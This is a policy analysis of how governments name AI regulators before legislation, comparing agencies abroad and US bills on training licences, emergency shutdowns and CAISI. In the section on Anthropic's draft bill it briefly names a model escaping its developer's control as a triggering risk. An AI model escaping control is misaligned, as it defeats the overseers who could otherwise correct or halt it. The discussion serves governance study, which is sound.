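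In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research under licence, a remarkable change from the vote on Powell's bill. Five years of orderly licensing probably reassured some MPs. The history of PGD suggests that it also mattered that scientists had campaigned hard and could now offer the prospect of preventing inherited disease. The two reasons are hard to separate because the voluntary licences also gave the scientists time to do that research.

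This case is encouraging for AI because a voluntary body developed a working procedure before Parliament acted. But most doctors wanted a statute that would protect their research from a ban, and ministers had promised one. AI developers have less reason to accept a voluntary licensor's refusals if they think a law may never come, or if a competitor can train a similar model abroad.

### The European Union

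The EU can act only where its member states have given it power by treaty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes and enforces laws, but the European Parliament and the member states' ministers normally have to adopt them. The Commission can organise its own staff without approval from either.

The European Commission established the European Artificial Intelligence Office before the AI Act became law, through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Negotiators had agreed the outline of the Act on December 8, 2023. Member states unanimously approved the text nine days after the decision, according to Munch (2024), in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The decision took effect on February 21, and the Act entered into force on August 1.

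The Commission made the AI Office part of its existing digital policy department, staffed it partly with people who already worked there and funded it from an existing EU technology programme. The Office could immediately start developing tests for general-purpose models, consulting developers and preparing for a code of practice. The Commission also told it to investigate possible infringements of the "forthcoming Regulation", which it could not do until that regulation took effect. The decision did not change national authorities' powers or impose duties on companies.

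Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of models that pose systemic risk to assess and reduce it. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

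Parliament and the member states gave these powers to the Commission, which must entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the Office by referring to the January 2024 decision. The Office's position is a little like that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States between 1988 and 2007, when the committee existed by executive order but handled reviews under a statutory power.

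Even with these powers in force, a developer needs no approval from the AI Office to start a training run.

### South Korea

South Korea's constitution allows the state to restrict citizens' rights and freedoms only by statute, and the president can issue decrees only to implement statutes or to use powers that statutes delegate. Setting up a research team is easier than creating a regulator that can restrict those rights. On November 27, 2024, the government opened an AI safety institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory that already had its own legal basis and staff.

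The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later, on December 26. The government promulgated it on January 21, 2025, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The act provides for an AI safety institute to study risks, develop evaluation methods and work with foreign counterparts. The science ministry enforces the act and can investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

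The institute's opening is very unlikely to have caused the Act, because the bill was already well advanced. It let the government begin recruiting while legislators finished their work, with little risk that they would choose a different design. The institute could not refuse anyone permission to train a model before or after the Act. The ministry cannot do so either, because the Act requires developers of the largest systems to manage risks but not to apply for a licence.

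### China

China's legislature has authorised the State Council, the country's cabinet, in advance to create licences first and codify them later, a power that the American, British and Indian executives lack. Under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, the council can create a licence by administrative regulation where no statute covers the matter or, when necessary, by issuing a decision. After creating a licence by decision, it should promptly propose a law to the national legislature or write a full regulation, unless the licence is temporary. A ministry acting alone cannot create a licence.

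On August 26, 2014, the State Council issued a short notice that authorised the Cyberspace Administration of China to manage internet content nationwide and enforce the rules on it. The Cybersecurity Law followed on November 7, 2016, and took effect on June 1, 2017.

During those years the Cyberspace Administration could refuse websites permission to publish news. It did not need to wait for the Cybersecurity Law because it had taken over a licensing system based on State Council rules. It also shares its staff and leadership with the office of a senior Communist Party body. A company that challenged its legal authority in court would have had little chance of winning.

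The Cyberspace Administration later became China's main regulator of generative AI, and in 2023 it issued interim measures with six other agencies. Under these measures, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a chatbot or similar service that can influence public opinion. This is officially a filing requirement, but companies generally wait for officials to accept the filing before they launch, so it is de facto licensing. The measures do not apply to development that a company keeps private, so they do not require permission to train.

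China still has no comprehensive AI statute. The State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it with more general language in the 2025 plan. Legislators instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 1, 2026. On November 3, 2026, the economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. Those standards could cover training.

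### India

In *Ram Jawaya Kapur v. State of Punjab* (1955), private publishers complained that Punjab's government had begun publishing school textbooks without a law allowing it. The Indian Supreme Court ruled that the executive could run such a business without a specific law, as long as the legislature voted the money, but that it would need a law to encroach on private rights.

On April 12, 1988, India's government created the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) by resolution to oversee the country's growing stock markets. SEBI could study the markets, draft rules and advise the finance ministry. A separate official, the Controller of Capital Issues, gave companies the main permission they needed, deciding under a 1947 Act whether they could sell new shares and at what price.

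The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) got its own legal powers through an ordinance on January 30, 1992. India's president can issue ordinances on the government's advice when Parliament is not sitting. They have the force of a statute but lapse six weeks after Parliament reassembles. Parliament replaced the SEBI ordinance with the SEBI Act that April. Brokers and other intermediaries then had to register with SEBI, which could refuse them. In May the government abolished the Controller of Capital Issues' power over share issues.

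The ordinance granted these powers almost three months before newspapers exposed the stockbroker Harshad Mehta in late April. His fraud, which shook the Bombay market that year, therefore can't explain the original statute, though it can explain later demands for a stronger SEBI.

### Which bodies could refuse permission?

Only two of these bodies could turn down an applicant before they had their own statutes. The Cyberspace Administration's refusals were binding because the Chinese cabinet had already created the licence, while the fertility authority relied on doctors to respect its refusals.

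| Body | Executive action | Power to refuse before its statute | What the statute added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers created it in November 2023 | None; developers give access by agreement | No statute yet |
| UK Digital Markets Unit | Launched inside an existing regulator in April 2021 | None of its own | Rules of conduct for designated companies, from January 2025 |
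| UK Voluntary Licensing Authority | Founded by two medical bodies at ministers' request in March 1985 | Yes, but unlicensed work was lawful | A successor with a criminal ban behind its licences, from August 1991 |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision of January 2024 | None | Commission powers to restrict models and fine providers, from August 2026 |
| South Korean AI safety institute | Opened inside a public laboratory in November 2024 | None | A research role; the ministry enforces |
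| Cyberspace Administration of China | State Council notice of August 2014 | Yes, for online news, under State Council rules | Wider cybersecurity powers, from June 2017 |
| Securities and Exchange Board of India | Government resolution of April 1988 | No statutory power; an official under a 1947 Act controlled share issues | Compulsory registration of brokers and others, from January 1992 |

None of the four bodies in the table that now work on AI, in Britain, the EU, South Korea and China, can require a developer to get permission before a training run, though their powers differ greatly. The regulator that the Commons committee wants would come closest, because it could pause a high-risk run already under way.

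## How would bills in Congress make an AI licensing agency statutory?

One bill in the US Congress would go further than Britain, the EU, South Korea or China by creating a department that could require permission before a training run. Most competing proposals would let companies train without permission and let officials intervene later. Whichever approach it chose, Congress would also have to decide what to do with the executive arrangements of 2026, including CAISI's testing agreements and the NSA's role under Executive Order 14409.

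### Permits from a new department

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493, and Rep. Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. At 10²⁵, the bill would cover the trillion-parameter run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the versions of it that use less compute because they have a smaller dataset or a mixture of experts.

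*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit system in which the department would issue credentials to laboratories that want to work on advanced AI. Laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their computer systems and data centres. The credential would be a licence to train, although it may apply to the laboratory as much as to any single training run.

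The bill would also ban some systems outright. The summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some frontier models arguably do that already, so the value of a permit would depend heavily on how the department interpreted the definition. A person who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

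The most unusual feature of H.R. 10538 is that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, even if that took years. Licensing laws normally leave an activity under the old rules until the regulator is ready, as Congress's 1984 law on rocket launches did. The bill's pause would give developers a strong reason to help the department open quickly, but a Senate that refused to confirm a secretary could prolong the pause without voting for it. A president who disliked the pause might declare a very small department fully staffed.

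### Registration and emergency orders

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train dangerous models, the law would cover fewer of them.

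Section 4(k) creates a registration requirement that resembles a training licence. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The statement gives the company's name, offices, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least once a year.

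The under secretary would have no stated ground for refusing a complete statement. Herbert Hoover was in much the same position under the Radio Act of 1912, which required him to license every qualified radio station. The penalty for failing to file is only $10,000 a day. A company that failed to file throughout a 98-day training run would owe $980,000, a little over 1% of the roughly $84 million cost of renting the chips. But the attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply.

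The bill would license auditors rather than developers. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization", which would report on the developer's safety at least every six months. The under secretary could revoke the auditor's licence.

Section 8, the bill's main control over training, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the secretary provided otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's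 outputs, so a developer could not use distillation to get around the order.

Suppose that on March 1 the secretary issued a provisional order against a training run. The developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing. If it did so on the last day, the secretary would have to decide by April 10, and the provisional order would lapse by April 15. A final order issued on April 10 would last until July 9, and the secretary could renew it on new findings. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June 2026 export control on Anthropic did, could therefore begin and end without any ordinary court review.

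In return, developers would be protected from other restrictions. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any official, including the president, could limit a frontier developer on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used another law for that purpose. Section 8 might not have blocked the Commerce Department's letter of June 12. Howard Lutnick based that letter partly on the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would get the models, and officials could argue that this risk is serious but not imminently catastrophic.

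The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The auditing clause expressly covers any state requirement to get "approval as a condition of" training or releasing a model. The bill would therefore prevent states from creating this kind of training licence, but it would not create a federal one.

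Trahan is now rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. None of the reported changes would require a developer to get permission before training.

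### Approval before release

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a developer could finish training a model and use it internally before the government made any decision. Schiff told a technology summit in October that companies' profit motive was too strong for self-policing to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

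Senate negotiators have considered combining a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Their draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement because the developer can proceed unless officials act in time.

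A mandatory test has the same weakness if nobody can block a model that fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires CAISI to evaluate each model before release but doesn't let it block the release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the think tank concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to finish evaluations on time.

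Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would start with tests and leave the decision on licensing for later. Under U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Energy Department would run a federal testing programme to give Congress evidence for future regulation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the programme would start within 90 days and have a trigger of 10²⁶ operations. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains that within 360 days Congress would also receive a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency. Congress has not passed the bill.

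Rep. Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing AI companies as well as releases. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would last ten years, and high-risk systems would also need approval before release. The proposal is still only a framework and does not yet define "AI company".

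### A judge's order to halt a model

Anthropic has written its own bill and shown it to members of Congress, Politico reported on October 16. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, but neither the department nor any other federal official could suspend one directly. The government would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale the FRONTIER Act requires for an emergency order.

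Under this draft, a developer could train and release a model without asking permission, but it would have to test the model, publish its safety plans and report major incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The draft's compute threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, which David Sacks thinks would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That is less of a concern if the final text also keeps the company-size test in Anthropic's June framework, which required either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

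Anthropic's draft bill would require officials to persuade a court before taking models offline. Anthropic would benefit from this requirement, since the Trump administration took its models offline in June with a letter. Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the company seems more worried about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He noted that those powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company they dislike.

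The main tradeoff is between acting quickly and preventing abuse. Requiring the government to go to court before acting would protect developers much better from a hostile official, but a model already attacking networks could do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first, which increases the risk of abuse, and sets deadlines to limit that risk.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further than the draft. In an outline published on November 30, he proposed requiring risk assessments before training and giving the government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also suggested a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The risk assessments would amount to licensing only if an official had to approve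 them.

### The SAFE AI Act outline

Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text. (Sen. Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the testing of models.)

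The outline reportedly includes limits on how fast capabilities may grow or on the inputs that go into development. Such a limit could stop training even without a licensing system. If regulators capped a run at 10²⁶ FLOP, the 1.2 × 10²⁶ run would be unlawful, while the version with the smaller dataset could start without an application. A cap is simpler to administer than a licence, but it applies equally to careful and careless developers.

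Most of the measures would reportedly take effect 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, they would start on September 1, 2028. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would use eight times as much compute by then. The delay would give officials time to write rules and hire staff, but the emergency authority would have to start earlier to be useful in the meantime.

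### The proposals compared

Only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would license training runs. The MONITOR Act and Jayapal's framework would license releases. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would license neither training runs nor releases, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have not announced a licence for either. A dash in the table marks a point that published summaries of the proposal do not settle.

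| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | SAFE AI Act outline | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Commerce, with a new under secretary | — | Commerce |
| Compute trigger | 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also depend on company size | — | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Permission to train | Yes | No; a yearly filing and fee | None announced; possible limits on growth or inputs | No |
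| Permission to release | Federal review of models | No; the same filing | None announced | No |
| Who tests | Department monitors models at every stage | Developers, with outside auditors | Developers, with outside reviewers | Developers, with registered evaluators |
| Emergency power | Training stops until the department is ready | Secretary can suspend training, release or internal use | Officials can stop dangerous models | Commerce can ask a judge to halt a model |
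| Court review | — | After a final order | Due process promised | Before any halt |
| State law | — | Overrides new state duties in three areas | States can be stricter | Overrides some state laws |
| Start | Pause first, permits later | Emergency orders at once; most duties after a year | Reportedly 18 months for most measures | — |
| Status, December 2026 | Introduced in both chambers; in committee | Introduced in the House; Trahan is revising it | Outline only | Private draft |

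### Bringing CAISI and the NSA under a statute

A new law can create a regulator without giving it the staff, records and test results that the executive has already assembled. Congress usually addresses this in a few clauses near the end of a bill. These clauses get less attention than the ones granting the regulator its powers, but they determine how soon it can use those powers.

The most direct proposal to make CAISI statutory was the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would formally establish CAISI and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, more than the $84 million a year that Rasser's source thought a proper testing centre needed. A later president could not then abolish CAISI by order. But MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would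 Preempt Some State Laws* describes CAISI's tasks as writing voluntary guidelines and evaluating AI systems, so codification alone would not give it the power to refuse a developer permission.

The June draft would also have put CAISI in charge of the outside auditors. LawAI opposed the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with stronger federal powers and a narrower override of state law would be an excellent first step. The FRONTIER Act then kept the core of the draft, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts, but dropped the part on CAISI and put the new under secretary in charge of the auditors.

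The FRONTIER Act has no clause that transfers CAISI's staff or functions. If it passed, the Commerce Department would have two AI offices: CAISI, with about 30 experienced testers, and the under secretary's office, with legal powers but no staff to use them. The secretary could ask the two to cooperate, but could not freely shift money from one to the other once Congress had appropriated it. A transfer clause would solve this by moving CAISI's functions, employees, records and unspent funds to the under secretary on a fixed date.

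If Congress created a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence, a transfer clause would matter even more, because the commerce secretary could no longer direct both bodies. Congress might instead leave CAISI where it is and give it a narrower statutory task. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct CAISI to monitor how well AI systems can develop their own successors.

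**Earlier agreements and decisions.** A savings clause keeps existing agreements, permissions and proceedings in force when the law changes. A developer may have told CAISI about weaknesses in its model on the understanding that CAISI could not punish it. If CAISI's staff then moved to an office that grants licences, Congress would have to say whether that agreement continued and whether licensing officials could read the earlier test results. Giving them access would speed up the first applications, but a developer that expected this would have good reason to share less with CAISI now.

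Congress would also need a rule for training runs already under way. It could exempt them, give them temporary permission or stop them, as the pause in H.R. 10538 would. Exempting them is simplest, but it would encourage developers to start large runs just before the deadline. Temporary permission for anyone who applied within, say, 30 days would avoid both that rush and the waste of stopping runs halfway.

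If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, the under secretary would have until August 28 to issue the main regulations, after public comment. Developers' safety frameworks and registrations would be due from March 1, 2028. The bill sets no delay for emergency orders, so the secretary could issue them immediately, before any regulation existed. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 could continue to cover ordinary releases during that year, because the bill does not repeal it.

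The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary charge large developers enough in fees to cover the cost of the registration system. It does not mention the cost of emergency investigations or auditor licensing, expressly let the office keep the fees, or authorise separate funding. A training licence would need a broader fee clause, since examining a planned run costs much more than processing a form. Jayapal would fund her whole charter authority from fees, which would free it from yearly budget fights but make it depend on the companies it regulates.

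**Sunset and review.** A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless Congress renews it. The one in the June draft would have ended the bill's override of state laws on AI development after three years. The FRONTIER Act has no sunset clause. The under secretary would review the safety regulations every year and the thresholds every two years, and congressional auditors would report annually on the market for outside auditors.

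An end date for a licensing power would be riskier than one for a limit on the states. If Congress failed to renew the power in time, as often happened with export controls, either training would immediately become unregulated or a president would look for an emergency power to keep the system going. Regular reviews would let Congress correct the law without that risk.

The NSA's role is harder to write into any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act does not mention the agency and would require the commerce secretary to consult only the under secretary before issuing an emergency order. The NSA's director could still decide which models pass the classified cyber threshold, because that decision does not restrict anyone. Officials could share the results with Commerce as evidence.

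For a developer's hearing, the FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give the developer "all information" behind a provisional order, with no exception at that point for classified evidence. If the order rested on an NSA test, the secretary would have to disclose the test or find other evidence. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to provide an unclassified summary, or to give the details to company lawyers with security clearances. William Greene lost his job in 1953 partly because he got neither a summary of the evidence against him nor a lawyer cleared to see it.

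In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado instead proposes codifying Executive Order 14409 so that later administrations could not easily reverse it. She also wants written notice, time to fix problems and a right of appeal before the government switches off a model. Codifying the order word for word would put the NSA's role into statute, along with Trump's statement that the order authorises no mandatory licence. Congress would have to remove that sentence and add a prohibition to turn the order into a licensing law.

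### Prospects after the November elections

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, by margins that Lau and colleagues put at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House.

That is not enough to pass a licensing law over Trump's objection. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, explains that most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need four Republican senators to pass, and an override would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks getting four is probably achievable, but that an override would be hard at the present level of concern. AP's *Beyond Nvidia,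 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that Trump still bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

The elections have already changed the bargaining over state law. In June and July, Trahan accepted limits on the states in exchange for Republican support for federal rules. Her revised bill would let states set stricter rules, as would the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Proposals that override more state law, such as Anthropic's, probably had their best chance before January.

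Democrats do not agree on a licence either. Rep. Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced development at the top of the party's agenda, but Wilkins is unsure whether moderates will support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Members also disagree about which agency should hold the powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Rep. Ted Lieu's plan to let the homeland security secretary order shutdowns, while the FRONTIER Act would give that power to Commerce. The choice affects which committees would oversee AI, and in November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over some of their work.

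Smaller measures could pass inside a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, which Congress used in 2025 to codify the limits on investment in Chinese technology. A provision making CAISI permanent would fit there more easily than one requiring a licence for training. Trump could sign such a bill without dropping his objection to binding rules, because CAISI would get secure funding but still could not stop a training run.

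## Should a government name the regulator first or wait for the statute?

A US law to license AI training may be years away, because Donald Trump opposes binding rules and Congress lacks the votes to override him. In the meantime, a president can choose a lead agency by executive order, find it some money and let it test models with developers' agreement. Supporters think this would leave the government better prepared when Congress acts. Opponents fear that officials would abuse the arrangement, or that it would take the place of a law.

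### The case for acting first

An agency cannot hire specialists, build secure computers and develop reliable tests on the day a licensing law takes effect. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) calls for preparing early. Bullock (2026) argues that governments should avoid over-regulating in the short term while building the institutions they would need to regulate far more powerful systems.

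The US government was unprepared for the release of Mythos in April 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and water systems, still had no access to the model.

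CISA also shows how long it takes to rebuild an agency. In November it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* (2026) reports that CISA has added more than 200 people and expects over 400 more, which would not replace everyone who left. In June the homeland security secretary said that hiring about 600 people could take a year, and by September some 250 candidates were waiting for security clearances. The administration's 2027 budget would also cut CISA's funding, by $707 million according to MeriTalk in April and by $385 million according to its November report.

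But naming a lead agency does not pay for any staff. CAISI was already the government's main office for testing frontier models, and it has had a bad year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director. The White House removed one, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. (The administration has since renamed the office CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in the title.)

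A president could do much to strengthen CAISI without Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that a properly equipped centre needs $84 million and even a limited version needs $26 million. It puts CAISI's 2026 funding at $15 million, including part of a loan. The missing $69 million could come from a research account of about $1.1 billion at CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Managers can move roughly 70% of that account, and the transfer would take about 9% of this flexible portion from other laboratories. Trump's 2027 budget request seeks a smaller increase, from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*.

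A lead agency might also stop officials from working against one another. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that Commerce, which had only a consulting role under Executive Order 14409, imposed its June export control on Anthropic before the order's testing process existed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but its results had little influence. The decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

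A designation probably would not have settled that contest, because a lead agency helps only if the president backs it when advisers disagree. Trump could have told his commerce secretary to wait for the test results with or without a lead agency. Since then he has created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, and his administration has planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an official who blamed coordination problems with Commerce.

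Congress could also learn from early testing what to put in a law, such as how long a review takes and which tests give reliable results. By July CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five developers, according to Rasser. But legislators learn very little from an agency that reports only to the White House. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

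### The case for waiting

A president can cancel whatever a predecessor set up by executive order, as Trump did with Joe Biden's reporting requirement. But the testing office Biden created survived under a new name and kept its agreements with developers. That suggests a president who acts first should use the time before a statute passes for hiring staff and developing tests, which a successor may want to keep. Being easy to reverse is also an advantage of an executive order, because a successor can correct a bad choice of agency.

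Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, worries more about arrangements that last. He is an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute and expects an approval process to expand and then pass to an administration with different aims. He notes that Chinese regulators came to withhold acceptance of a company's filing until they were satisfied with its model's answers. In the United States, a condition about cyber weapons could become one about a model's political answers. Unlike a Chinese company, a US developer could challenge such a condition in court, but only if it was willing to risk a fight with the government. Loesel objects to early approval but would keep CAISI's voluntary tests.

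Conner, of the Center for American Progress, fears that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. Conner does not allege that either has happened.

The government could avoid some of the secrecy without a new law. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a proposal for federally funded research centres to check the classified tests and for NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. These measures are sensible, and the centres' staff can hold clearances, but a president who found the secrecy useful could cancel them.

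Naming a regulator first may weaken Congress's incentive to legislate, because legislators may turn to other issues if an agency appears to be handling the problem. Gerald Ford's officials hoped for this effect when they created the foreign investment committee in 1975. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In mid-June, the Brennan Center described Congress as "missing in action" on AI, but on June 25 a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

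Transformer reports that the bill would authorise only $20 million and mostly confirm what CAISI already does. The executive arrangement did not stop Congress from legislating, but it may have encouraged a modest bill. Members could pass a bill like this and feel they had dealt with the matter.

In his interview with Transformer, Bullock suggested that little might happen until an AI system frightened or hurt people, and that lawmakers might then suddenly want to strengthen CAISI. If he is right, Congress will have no time to design an agency and will probably give new powers to an existing one. This increases both the benefit of having a competent agency ready and the harm of having chosen a poor one.

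**Favours for large firms.** Just Security warns that the June order could let officials and a few developers keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely, leaving smaller companies to lobby for a place in that group. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a related complaint about OpenAI's plan for federal regulation, which it thinks treats the leading companies as indispensable partners instead of regulated parties.

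Rasser replies that having no agency is worse. The June shutdown began after Amazon's chief executive privately told the treasury secretary about a reported flaw in a competitor's models. No independent body validated the claim, and nobody published a written finding. An agency that had to publish its reasons, and whose staff could not move straight to the companies they had tested, would be harder to capture. This is a convincing argument for the statutory agency Rasser wants, but a lead agency under an executive order would have those safeguards only as long as the president kept them.

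### Which agency?

The best agency for testing models may be a poor choice for licensing them. Five candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Technical skill | Handling of secrets | Enforcement experience | Independence | Conflict of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Export licensing; has relied on CAISI to assess models | Used to confidential applications | Strong | Answers to the commerce secretary | Its department promotes American business |
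| CAISI | Strong, but about 30 staff | Needs more secure computing | None | Directors have come and gone quickly | Same department as BIS |
| NSA | Strong on hacking | Strong, but can publish little | None over AI developers | A military agency; political purge of its leaders in 2025 | It might want a model's hacking skills for itself |
| Energy Department | Weapons laboratories and supercomputers | Strong | Limited | Answers to the president | Works with AI companies on supercomputing |
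| New commission | None at first | None at first | None at first | Depends on its voting rules | Small, if it has only one job |

A president who acts before Congress cannot really choose the last option, because a commission created by order could only advise.

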